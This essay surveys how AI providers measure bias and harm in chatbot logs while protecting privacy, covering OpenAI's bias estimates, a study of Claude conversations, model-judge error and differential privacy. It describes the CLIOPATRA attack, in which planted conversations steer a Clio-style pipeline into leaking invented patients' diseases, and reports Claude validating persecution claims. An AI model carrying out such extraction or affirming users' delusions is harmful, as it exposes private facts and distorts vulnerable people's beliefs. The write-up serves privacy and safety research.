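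OpenAI still uses a version of the test. In the GPT-5.6 card, the user opens with "Hi, I'm [NAME]", the chatbot greets them by name, and the user makes a request, such as for a fairytale. OpenAI chose the more than 600 requests because they had produced high rates of bias in an earlier model, GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o rates the differences between answers to male and female names. Because the requests are about ten times as likely to produce bias as ordinary traffic, OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in everyday use.

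Dividing by ten is questionable because that factor describes how one older model behaved on these requests, and a newer model may have improved most on the kind of request that developers know to test. Suppose a new model shows bias on 1% of the hard requests and 0.5% of ordinary ones. The published estimate would be 0.1%, a fifth of the true rate. A fresh replay of real first messages would measure the true rate directly, as one did in 2024. The fixed set is useful for a different reason: OpenAI can put the same questions to every model and see whether the scores rise or fall.

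OpenAI draws a similar distinction in its 2025 system card for GPT-5.1. Measurements on live traffic show how common a problem is and can detect changes in user behavior, whereas offline tests focus on conversations close to the worst case. A developer needs both, and their results aren't interchangeable.

### The 0.01% estimate for political bias

OpenAI reached its October 2025 estimate, that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, by applying the judge from its 500-question test to a sample of real traffic. The judge, GPT-5 thinking, looked for five faults:

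- dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms
- amplifying the political slant of the user's question
- stating political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate and the user didn't ask for just one
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

It then gave the response an overall score between 0 and 1. OpenAI's evaluation covered text answers but not behaviour tied to web search, where the choice of sources could add its own bias.

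All five faults describe a single response, so a chatbot can have a systematic skew without showing any of them. This limitation is more serious than the list's length or wording. For example, a chatbot could always give both sides of a tax debate but put the same party's argument first in 70% of its answers. Each answer is balanced, and the judge should pass every one. To find the lean, someone would have to record which argument came first in each answer and count. The 0.01% figure estimates how often ChatGPT gives a visibly biased answer, but it is little help in judging whether its answers lean when taken together.

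OpenAI's figure of "less than 0.01%" is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code, and OpenAI doesn't publish the share that are political. If one response in a hundred is political, the figure means that fewer than 1% of political responses are biased. If only one in a thousand is political, up to 10% of political responses could be biased. Even 0.01% can be a lot of answers, since 0.01% of a billion responses is 100,000.

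OpenAI also doesn't say how many responses it sampled, what score counted as a sign of bias, or how often the judge was wrong. Even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so some cut-off must separate ordinary imperfection from "signs of bias", and moving it could change the estimate a great deal.

Unless OpenAI corrected the raw count, the judge must have flagged fewer than one response in 10,000, and so must have raised very few false alarms. But the count doesn't show how many biased responses the judge missed. It could have reported less than 0.01% whether it caught 90% of them or only 10%. If it caught only 10%, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%.

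Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* pointed out that OpenAI had conducted the evaluation itself, against its own rulebook, in a field with no agreed definition of political bias. Outsiders can put political questions to ChatGPT and grade the answers by their own standards, but they cannot check the estimate for real traffic, because only OpenAI has that traffic and it has published only a simplified version of the judge's instructions. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that fairness depends on context, so nobody can specify the right outcome for a system used in every context. They propose obligations about process instead, including that providers disclose enough for outside researchers to study fairness. Publishing even the sample size, the cut-off and the share of political questions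 for OpenAI's estimate would be a considerable improvement, and would reveal nothing about any user.

### Looking at whole conversations

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude comes closer to that standard. They published their full instructions to the judges so that other companies could run the same analysis. They also worked with whole conversations, so they could see the slow escalation that replay misses, but they could not change anything about the user.

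The sample was 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical requests, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each conversation for the risk that it would distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The team calls this risk "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

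Severe cases of each kind occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018%. In the second group, people sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These two figures are probably too low, since most people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot.

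The rates varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up roughly 40% of the total. Moderate or severe potential was also more common when the user seemed vulnerable, for example because of a bereavement or a mental health crisis. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

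The study can't show whether Claude treats vulnerable people worse. They bring different problems and may ask for validation more insistently, and Claude might respond the same way to anybody who wrote the same words. The invoicing and spreadsheet example has the same ambiguity. A model judge also rated both the vulnerability and the chatbot's conduct from the same transcript, so a distressing conversation could push both ratings up. Replaying a conversation with a line about a recent bereavement added or removed would test for different treatment directly, though only for one turn. The log study does establish where the risk falls, which matters to a developer whatever the cause.

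User ratings would not have revealed the problem. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations submitted as feedback, those flagged for moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. The share of conversations flagged also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the rise. The researchers could not tell whether Claude changed, its users changed, or different people started sending feedback.

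### When the judge is wrong

All of these rates come from a model judge, and the effect of its mistakes depends on how common the behaviour is. If the judge flags 90% of true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 98% of the rest unflagged (its specificity), the running example's rates of 6% and 4% would come out as about 7.3% and 5.5%. The standard correction for judge error recovers the true figures, but the study then needs about 3,000 relevant conversations per group.

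For rarer behaviour the same judge becomes almost useless. The table shows what it would report for 100,000 conversations.

| True rate | True cases caught | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5,400 | 1,880 | 7.28% |
| 4% | 3,600 | 1,920 | 5.52% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 2.88% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 2.09% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 2,000 | 2.01% |

False alarms outnumber true cases once the true rate falls below about 2.2%. At 0.1%, there are 22 false alarms for every true case. The correction still works in principle, but it subtracts 2% from 2.09%, so the result depends on knowing the false-alarm rate exactly. If that rate were really 1.9% rather than 2%, the corrected estimate would be slightly below zero.

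Screening out irrelevant conversations reduces false alarms, because the judge can't misrate conversations it doesn't receive. In the Claude study, the most common severe problem was found in about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%), or roughly 1% of the 110,233 that reached the second judge. The figure can therefore be informative even if that judge's specificity is below 99.9%. But if the judge wrongly rated 1% of the conversations it received as severe, false alarms alone could account for the whole figure.

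False alarms by the judge could inflate the estimate, and the published validation is too small to rule this out. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, and the judge matched 74% of those 350 ratings exactly. Fifty conversations are far too few to tell a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. The screening model's errors, by contrast, lower the estimate. In a test on feedback conversations, it discarded about 12% of those rated moderate or severe.

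The summaries are good evidence that many of the flagged cases are real, because they describe specific conduct, such as Claude answering "CONFIRMED" to claims of persecution. They also show that a judge looking for users who treated Claude as their master mistakenly flagged some who made Claude call *them* master. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the rates as precise.

A developer can reduce false alarms by sending every flagged conversation to a second judge. If 0.1% of conversations are true cases, a second judge with the same accuracy and independent errors would leave 81 true cases and 40 false alarms per 100,000 conversations, instead of 90 and 1,998. But two copies of the same model won't have independent errors, because they will tend to misjudge the same conversations.

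Comparing groups is easier than estimating a rate, because false alarms that are equally common in both groups largely cancel. In the net harmful-stereotype rate, the judge's false alarms affect the forward and reverse ratings equally, so the subtraction removes them. Misses don't cancel, and they can hide a real skew if they are more common in one group. If the judge in the running example caught 90% of the recommendations to group B but only 60% of those to group A, the corrected rates would both be about 4%, leaving no gap.

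The only remedy for that is more human labels, separately for each group, and rare behaviour requires a great many of them. If people check $n$ innocent conversations and find that the judge raised no false alarms, they can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below about $3/n$. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, the level of OpenAI's political estimate, they would have to read about 30,000 innocent conversations whose users had given permission, and the judge would have to be right about every one.

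## Can private facts leak out of the published patterns?

Nobody outside the provider sees Rosa Delgado's words, but outsiders may see the name, description and size of the cluster that contains her conversation. In August 2026 Anthropic published the clusters from three studies by outside researchers, so anyone can now search them for traces of a particular person. Even if a cluster description doesn't name Rosa, she has lost her privacy if an acquaintance can tell from it that she has an illness she kept secret.

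### Why the safeguards give no guarantee

The 2024 design has four layers of protection: redacted summaries, a minimum cluster size, redacted cluster descriptions and a model judge that scores those descriptions for privacy. To test the layers, Tamkin and colleagues had the judge rate material from 5,000 Claude conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

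This count leaves out any leak that the judge can't recognise. The judge classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. But the researchers made the unsafe examples by adding invented private details, such as names and addresses, to safe descriptions, so the test mainly showed that the judge detects details of that kind.

People can be identified without their names. Li (2026) gave AI agents with web search 24 redacted interviews from a study by Anthropic, and the agents linked six of the interviews to specific scientific works. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents also identified people behind redacted chatbot conversations by checking small clues against public sources. Both studies used the text of individual conversations, but a cluster description blends many summaries and gives an agent far fewer clues.

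*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this blending as loosely based on k-anonymity, a rule under which every published record looks the same as at least $k-1$ others. The rule protects Rosa only if the observer knows nothing about the other records. Suppose her cluster holds $n$ conversations and one person wrote $m$ of them. That person can rule out their own, which leaves only $n-m$ that could be Rosa's. If they wrote 49 out of 50, the only one left is hers. Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts, but one person can open many accounts. The automated accounts that Clio detected asking for search-engine keywords had formed a large cluster of their own.

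The other three layers depend on models following instructions. Liu and colleagues warn that instructions that work on one model may fail on its successor. Razeghi (2026) points out in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* that telling a model not to identify people puts no mathematical limit on what it reveals, whereas differential privacy does. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that no single layer was perfect and that formal guarantees are hard to apply to rich descriptions in ordinary language. They relied on the layers to catch one another's mistakes, but warned that several might fail on the same conversation.

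### An attack on a copy of Clio

*CLIOPATRA*, by researchers at University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google, tested whether an attacker could make all the layers fail together. The team built its own copy of the 2024 design, so the experiment put no real user at risk. A model wrote 100 medical conversations, each giving an invented patient's age, gender, symptoms and disease. The researchers mixed these targets with 1,000 conversations from WildChat and ran the attack once for each target.

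The attacker knows the patient's age, gender and one symptom, as a colleague might, and wants to learn the disease. They plant conversations that resemble the patient's, so that the system groups them with the patient's in one cluster. The planted text also steers the models towards keeping the disease in the published description, which the attacker then reads.

Someone who knows a symptom can also guess the disease. To measure how often such guesses would be right, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same facts and a list of 47 possible diseases, and it chose correctly for 22% of the targets. The table shows how much the attacker improved on that 22% when different families of models ran the copy of Clio.

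| Models running the copy | Correct, guessing if necessary | Answered without guessing | Share of those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |

For the first column of results, the attacker used a model to look for clues in the descriptions. A simple text search did worse, with 34% for Claude and 71% for Qwen. In the other two columns, the attacker used the text search and gave no answer when it found nothing.

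The paper's headline finding is that an attacker can extract sensitive information from up to 65% of medical chats with nearly 100% precision. This matches the Qwen result in these columns, where the attacker answered for 65 targets and was right about 64. The equivalent figure is 17% for Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions.

The success rates in the first column overstate the leak because they include lucky guesses. With Claude models, the text search found the disease for 17 targets, and guessing must have supplied the other 17 that make up the 34% success rate. The attack's advantage over guessing also depends on how good the guesser is. When the researchers improved the guesser with worked examples, guessing alone reached 36% and the attack 44%, so the advantage shrank from 12 points to 8. The 17 answers found in the descriptions are stronger evidence of a leak,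 because all were correct and guessing would have been right for only four of those patients. The attacker also knows which answers to trust, which makes the leak more useful to a blackmailer than a higher average success rate would.

The first layer stopped many leaks, because Claude's summaries left out the disease in 51 of the 100 conversations. But across the four families of models, the judge passed all 163 descriptions from which an attacker had confidently extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the top score for privacy.

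The 98% test result doesn't contradict this, because the two tests used different kinds of private information. The judge's task is to decide whether a text identifies somebody. An age, a gender and a disease can identify a patient to someone who already knows the other facts, but not to a stranger. A more capable judge with the same instructions might well give the same scores, and using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge throughout made no difference.

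Some of the conditions favoured the attacker. Every target conversation stated the age, gender, symptoms and disease together, while real users often leave some of these out. The team also tried to extract API keys, the secret codes that let one program use another, and succeeded in 56 of 100 coding conversations. But those conversations included an instruction for the chatbot to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made a model more likely to copy it into the summary.

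The attack succeeded less often when the system held more conversations. In a further test with Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms instead of one could confidently extract the disease for 26% of the targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. With more conversations, the planted ones were less likely to end up in the target's cluster.

At 100,000 conversations, the attacker's confident answers were still all correct, but they covered only 2% of the 100 targets, or two people. Guessing from five symptoms was right 53.2% of the time, so two guesses would both be right about 28% of the time. The run with 1,000 conversations is more convincing because the attacker answered for 26 targets and made no mistakes. The 2% is a share of the people an attacker singles out, so it doesn't mean that 2,000 of the 100,000 conversations leaked. *CLIOPATRA* argues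 that a few people would remain exposed even among millions of conversations. This is plausible, but the largest experiment used 100,000 conversations, compared with 250,000 in each of Anthropic's published studies.

### An audit of the real results

Before publishing those studies, Anthropic gave the clusters to Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab, a group known for research on the limits of anonymisation. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. Anthropic reports that the team could not re-identify any user.

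The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence. When many people use the same tool, their conversations can contain the same distinctive phrases, which can then appear in the cluster's description. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, because the team could not connect the project to any identifiable person or organisation. But the distinctive wording had passed through every layer of privacy protection, including a review of each cluster by Anthropic's staff. The company plans to require substantially more users per cluster, change how it generates descriptions and run the team's linking method itself before each release.

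The Imperial team used a written threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Anthropic based its attacker on the "motivated intruder" defined by the UK's data protection regulator, a competent person who will use any public resource to identify someone. Anthropic also assumes that the intruder has the most capable AI models and knows how the system works. It counts it as harm if the intruder links a person to their use of Claude, or learns something sensitive about a person, a small group or an organisation. One of its examples is inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition, so the kind of leak in *CLIOPATRA* would count as a violation if it happened.

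The threat model has no fixed minimum size for a safe group. Anthropic considers it much less serious if a cluster about swimming can be narrowed to 20 real people than if a cluster about ending a relationship can.

### Is planting conversations practical?

Anthropic assumes an intruder who works only from published results. The company also considered an attacker who plants conversations, but judged the attack "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic reveals the dates of a study only afterwards, so the attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when to do so or what the researchers were asking. The conversations would then have to be picked in random sampling, form a large enough cluster and pass both automated and human review.

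Sampling alone makes the attack much harder. If a study samples one conversation in every hundred, the target's conversation has a 1% chance of being included. Even at the 2% success rate from the largest experiment, the attack would then succeed about once in 5,000 studies. The real chance would be lower still, because that experiment included every planted conversation, and sampling would leave most of them out. The attack would be more likely to work on a target who discusses the same illness every day.

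In reply, the *CLIOPATRA* team argues that published results and wider access give attackers a motive. Anyone can now read the descriptions, and Anthropic hopes to open the programme to more researchers. When results stay inside a company, an outside attacker needs the help of an employee who can read them. In *Research highlight*, Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted, calls the attack a new version of a decades-old way of defeating k-anonymity and criticises the 2024 paper for overlooking it. Before the August release, he also acknowledged that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly. That reason no longer applies to the published studies.

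Anthropic is probably right that the attack is a poor way to learn about an ordinary person. The argument is weaker for a politician or a company director, whose secrets may be worth a lot of effort. Requiring more users per cluster would make the attack harder, because the attacker would need more accounts, but it would not limit what could leak the way a formal guarantee would.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. *CLIOPATRA* tested planted conversations on a copy of the 2024 design, with invented patients and no human reviewers. A second version of the attack, intended to get past human review, worked on 25% of targets with Claude models, compared with 26% for the first. But the researchers measured how inconspicuous it was by counting the descriptions that still mentioned an age, gender or symptom, about 15% with Claude. The Imperial team tested real results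 and received the clusters only after every safeguard had run, too late to plant anything.

Neither study planted conversations in Anthropic's live system and followed them through sampling and human review. Anthropic could do this without endangering anyone by creating accounts for invented patients, having a separate team try to expose their diseases, and counting how many diseases appeared in the final descriptions. This would provide a measured leak rate, at least for the attacks the team tried, instead of a judgement about what is practical.

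Researchers studying skews can also reduce the risk by publishing less text. If they ask a fixed question, such as whether the chatbot recommended its owner's product, they can publish only counts, so a planted conversation can't cause the published results to name a disease. *CLIOPATRA* acknowledges that this kind of open-ended extraction is unlikely with predefined labels, which OpenAI has used to study ChatGPT conversations.

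Published counts can still reveal facts about individual conversations. In an example from Anthropic's threat model, a cluster of 100 conversations shows "low" frustration in 70% and "medium" in 29%. The system hides the remaining category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that one conversation was "high". Large counts can be revealing too. If all 100 conversations in a cluster fall in the same category, anyone who knows that Rosa's conversation is in the cluster also knows its category.

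## What does differential privacy guarantee, and which skews does it hide?

A change in a published count can also expose someone. Suppose a provider reports that its chatbot recommended the company's own product in 112 of group A's conversations. Rosa Delgado then deletes her account, and the provider corrects the figure to 111. Anyone who knows why the figure changed knows that the chatbot recommended the company's product to Rosa. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to every figure before publication, so that a change of one could easily come from the noise.

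### What the definition promises

Imagine two sets of logs, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one contains Rosa's conversation and the other doesn't. A method $M$, which involves some randomness, turns either set into published results. The method is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of logs and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

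Adding or removing one record can multiply the chance of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The factor is 1.1 when the privacy budget $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1, and about 22,000 when it is 10. If $\delta$ is 0, someone who starts out 50% sure that Rosa's conversation is in the logs can become at most 52.5% sure at a budget of 0.1, 73% sure at 1, and 99.995% sure at 10. A budget of 10 therefore guarantees very little privacy, although a method may leak much less than its budget allows.

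The allowance $\delta$ allows the guarantee to fail rarely. A method that published each conversation in full with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the definition. If $\delta$ were one divided by the number of conversations, that method would expose one person's conversation on average, so $\delta$ should be much smaller.

The guarantee holds whatever the other records contain. An attacker who surrounds Rosa's conversation with planted ones, as in *CLIOPATRA*, can still learn no more about hers than $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ allow. But differential privacy still lets people learn general facts, and nobody could use it to find a skew otherwise. If the published figures show that the chatbot pushes its owner's product on small bakeries, readers can guess what it told Rosa, and they could have made the same guess if she had never used the chatbot.

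### How the noise works

For counts, the usual tool is the Laplace mechanism. In its whole-number version, it adds a random number $z$ with probability

$$\Pr(z)\;\propto\;e^{-\varepsilon|z|/\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the most that one record can change the count. The standard deviation of the noise is roughly $\sqrt{2}\,\Delta/\varepsilon$, or about 1.4 when both $\Delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are 1.

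Suppose the provider publishes 115. If Rosa's conversation is in the logs, the true count is 112 and the noise must have been +3, which happens 2.3% of the time. If it isn't, the true count is 111 and the noise must have been +4, which happens 0.85% of the time. The first probability is 2.7 times the second, which is the limit for a budget of 1. Any other published number would also make one of the two probabilities 2.7 times the other.

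Three rules determine how much privacy budget a set of results uses. Under basic composition, budgets add up when several results draw on the same records, so ten counts with a budget of 1 each use 10 in total. Under parallel composition, results drawn from separate records use only as much as the largest budget among them. Comparing group A with group B on one question therefore uses no more budget than counting one group, but comparing them on thirty questions uses thirty times as much, or makes each count thirty times as noisy if the total budget stays fixed. Under the post-processing rule, nothing done to the noisy results afterwards, including giving them to a language model, uses any more of the budget.

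### A message, a conversation or a person?

Differential privacy protects one record, and the provider decides what a record is. Suppose Rosa has 50 conversations of ten messages each about the same illness. Message-level protection hides whether she sent any particular message. Conversation-level protection hides whether she had any particular conversation. Only user-level protection hides whether she discussed the illness at all.

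A guarantee for each conversation weakens quickly for someone who has many. At a budget of 1 per conversation, the limit for Rosa's 50 together is 50, so they could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to $e^{50}$, a 22-digit number. The noise may still hide her, but the definition no longer guarantees it. Budgets also add up over time. If a provider publishes new user-level figures every month at a budget of 1, the total for someone who chats all year is 12.

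Most people would expect "privacy" to mean user-level protection, but that needs more noise. If one person can contribute 50 conversations to a count, $\Delta$ is 50 instead of 1.

### Finding 6% against 4% through the noise

In the running example, 1,860 relevant conversations per group should produce about 112 recommendations to group A and 74 to group B. The expected gap, calculated from the unrounded figures, is about 37. Chance alone gives that gap a standard deviation of about 13.

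If each person contributes one conversation and the privacy budget is 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 on each count and 2 on the gap between them, which is small next to the gap's sampling standard deviation of 13. If each person may contribute 50 conversations, the noise standard deviations rise to 71 and 100, far too large to reliably detect a gap of 37. A test that would detect that gap 80% of the time without the added noise would detect it only about 7% of the time with it, barely above the test's false-alarm rate.

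But the privacy noise doesn't grow with the data. With a hundred times as many conversations, the expected gap is 3,720, and the noise on it still has a standard deviation of 100. The table shows how many conversations would restore the original 80% chance of finding the gap.

| Most conversations one person may contribute | Standard deviation of the noise on each count | Relevant conversations needed per group |
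|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1,900 |
| 10 | 14 | 3,900 |
| 50 | 71 | 15,000 |

If 1% of conversations are relevant, the last row requires searching 3 million conversations, which is feasible for a large provider. The true number would be somewhat higher, because the table treats one person's conversations as independent.

A provider could avoid the extra noise by keeping one conversation per person and ignoring the rest, but this could hide a skew that mainly affects heavy users. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google handles the choice. Its system sets aside a random part of the data, uses it to estimate how much people typically contribute, and caps each person's contribution near the 83rd percentile. This estimate also needs noise, because otherwise an attacker could mix Alice's data with 82 invented users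 who contribute to one category and 17 who contribute to two. The 83rd percentile would then be the number of categories Alice contributed to, which would reveal whether she had contributed to a second, embarrassing one.

Readers can also misinterpret noisy figures. In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025), Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues gave 15 people with data science experience Wikipedia page-view tables, some rounded and some differentially private. Participants used simple error figures easily but struggled to work out confidence intervals across several noisy numbers. Because the differentially private table was more useful, several wrongly concluded that its privacy was weaker. Measuring a skew always involves comparing noisy numbers, so a provider should publish the margin of error for the difference between them.

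### Urania: noise for descriptions as well as counts

Adding 3 to a count makes sense, but nobody can add 3 to a sentence. Urania, the Google system that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, gets around this by adding noise before any model writes a description. It works in five steps:

1. As in Clio, models summarise each conversation and turn the summary into an embedding.
2. A private version of k-means finds noisy cluster centres. The program then assigns each conversation to its nearest centre, but never publishes the assignments.
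3. The program adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size is too small.
4. A model reads summaries of a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. The program counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
5. Another model writes the cluster's name and description from those keywords alone.

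Under the post-processing rule, the privacy guarantee extends to the last step. The writing model never receives a conversation or a summary, so an instruction hidden in someone's chat can't make it repeat a secret. The fixed keyword list must also protect privacy, because a keyword found in only one conversation could expose that conversation. The team built some versions of the list from public chats and others from the private ones, with noise added.

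Liu and colleagues tested the system on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared its descriptions with those from a simplified copy of Clio. The table shows how much the topics overlapped, with 1 meaning complete agreement.

| Budget for cluster centres | Budget for keyword counts | Topic overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | 0.91 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.08 |

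The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300 between the second row and the last, largely because of the private k-means. As its noise increased, it produced fewer centres, and some were so far from any data that no conversation was assigned to them.

The paper labels the last row "high privacy", but the cluster sizes and the keyword list each used another 1 of privacy budget, bringing the total to 5. At that level, a single conversation can change the probability of an output by a factor of nearly 150. The second row, the only noisy setting that kept most of the topics, has a total budget of 17. On this dataset, Urania could not offer both useful descriptions and a strong guarantee.

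Model judges chose the private descriptions over the ordinary ones in 62 to 70% of comparisons, but this is weak evidence of quality because both kinds scored under 1.4 out of 5 when a model rated them separately. In one conversation, a user asked only whether the assistant spoke Russian. The ordinary pipeline filed it under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A model judge may choose a description that sounds comprehensive even when it omits the conversation's main subject. Liu and colleagues suspect that people would notice such omissions more readily.

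Their test of actual leakage was also small. They ran both pipelines on 100 invented conversations, with and without one about a medical matter, and tried to tell from the results whether that conversation had been included. Their detector scored 0.58 on the ordinary pipeline and 0.53 on Urania, where guessing would score 0.5. With only 200 runs, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.05, so the case for Urania's privacy rests on the proof.

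Google has since used Urania on real traffic, where there is far more data and the added noise matters less. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. They reported about 800 clusters and the share of conversations with each of 21 features, such as a request to change the lighting. The total privacy budget for everything they published was at most 0.04 per conversation, with $\delta$ equal to zero. Someone with 50 such conversations has a combined limit of 2, so protecting each conversation also gives that person some meaningful protection.

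Random sampling helps to make such a low figure possible, because a conversation that nobody samples can't affect the results. If a study samples a share $q$ of all conversations and adds enough noise for a budget of $\varepsilon_0$ within the sample, the overall budget is

$$\varepsilon=\ln\!\left(1+q\,(e^{\varepsilon_0}-1)\right)$$

With one conversation in a hundred sampled, noise suited to a budget of 1.6 gives an overall budget just under 0.04.

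The study found patterns in what people asked for, not in what Gemini gave them. For example, the researchers could count requests to add people to a picture, but they couldn't tell whether the people in the resulting pictures were mostly men. They also couldn't check the labels against the conversations. They treat the results as evidence of directions and rough rankings, not precise rates.

### Why small groups and rare topics vanish first

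Noise of a fixed size distorts small counts more than large ones. With a privacy budget of 1 and one conversation per person, the noise is less than 0.1 percentage points for a group of 1,860 conversations but nearly 3 points for a group of 50. The uncertainty due to chance also grows as a group shrinks, but more slowly. The providers' safeguards against exposing individuals then remove many small groups.

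In Urania, these losses can come from the noise added to keyword counts. In the strictest setting, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 7, because one conversation can affect five keywords. Among 200 keywords that nobody in a cluster used, the highest noisy count will typically be about 25. A keyword that appeared in ten conversations can therefore easily rank below one that appeared in none.

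When the keyword list comes from private conversations, a threshold keeps out rare words. For five keywords per conversation and a $\delta$ of one in a million, Liu and colleagues' formula sets the threshold at 8 conversations for a budget of 10, 66 for a budget of 1, and 541 for a budget of 0.1. A word that appears in exactly the threshold number of conversations has slightly less than an even chance of getting onto the list. At a budget of 1, most diseases mentioned in only 30 conversations would be left off. But one person who mentioned a rare disease in 100 conversations could probably get it onto the list alone, because the threshold is a number of conversations, not people.

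The losses may not fall evenly across topics. Between the first two noisy settings in the table, Urania lost 11% of its clusters but 36% of its topic overlap. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically excludes some kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. An auditor would need to know which kinds, because the missing conversations might be in a minority language or about an unusual illness.

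Better engineering can reduce this problem. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that drops embeddings and k-means. A model extracts keywords from every conversation, the program publishes only those whose noisy counts pass a threshold, and a model proposes topics from the published keywords. The system then repeats the process within each topic. When the privacy budget shrinks, the topics become broader instead of incoherent. In tests on six public text collections, none of which contained full chatbot conversations, Calliope's descriptions matched their clusters much better than Urania's did. On the largest collection, Calliope cost about $175 to run, compared with $40 for Urania.

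If no keyword passes the threshold in Calliope, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. The results will still look sensible, but they will contain predictable topics, and an open-ended search for skews is meant to find unexpected ones.

Differential privacy limits how small a skew any test can reliably detect, however well the test is engineered. Suppose a skew exists only in the conversations of $k$ people and would disappear if their data were removed. If a test raises false alarms 5% of the time, and $\delta$ is zero, the definition implies that it can detect this skew at most $e^{k\varepsilon}\times 5\%$ of the time. For the test to detect it 80% of the time, $e^{k\varepsilon}$ must be at least 16. With user-level protection, the skew must therefore affect at least 28 people at a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, or at least three at a budget of 1. Practical methods will need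 many more. Because a skew that harms only a handful of people can have little effect on the results, an absent row or a flat figure is no evidence that the chatbot treated them fairly.

### OpenAI Signals measures use, not conduct

OpenAI regularly publishes noisy statistics about ChatGPT under the name Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on plans for individuals. It shows how many messages concern each topic, how many are for work, and how use differs by age, by region, and between users with typically masculine and typically feminine names. It leaves out countries with too little data.

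Version 1.0 of the data dictionary describes the method for messages up to December 2025. OpenAI sampled 100,000 messages a month from accounts with a declared age of at least 18, removed identifying details, and had models classify the messages without anyone reading them. It then added Gaussian noise, with a total privacy budget of 2 and a $\delta$ of one divided by the number of messages sent by users in the sample over the period. That $\delta$ is fairly loose, although Gaussian noise doesn't fail by revealing a whole message.

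One message can affect up to 21 of the tables, and the weighting can count it as up to 1.5 messages in each. For bell-curve noise, these effects combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives $1.5\times\sqrt{21}\approx 6.87$. Publishing 21 tables therefore requires about 4.6 times as much noise as publishing one, not 21 times as much.

The guarantee covers a single message, so it is formally weak for someone who sends thousands. In practice, sampling protects most people, since 100,000 messages can come from at most 100,000 of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Sampling also reduces the noise. If OpenAI sampled one message in 10,000, the noise on each count would have a standard deviation of about three messages, much smaller than the uncertainty from sampling for most topics.

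The tables describe only what people ask ChatGPT, because the classifiers label the user's last message. ChatGPT could start recommending one company's products to everybody without changing any of the figures. The tables also don't show how many questions each group asks about products, because version 1.0 combines shopping questions with recipes and requests for specific facts.

OpenAI could add a table about ChatGPT's behavior with little loss of privacy. A model judge would record whether each reply to a shopping question recommended a given product, and OpenAI would publish noisy counts by group. If 1% of messages were relevant and the two groups were equal in size, each monthly sample would contain 500 relevant messages per group. With an accurate judge and noise of about three messages per count, five or six months of samples would be enough to detect the gap between recommendation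 rates of 6% and 4%.

### Sealed hardware: keeping the text from the provider

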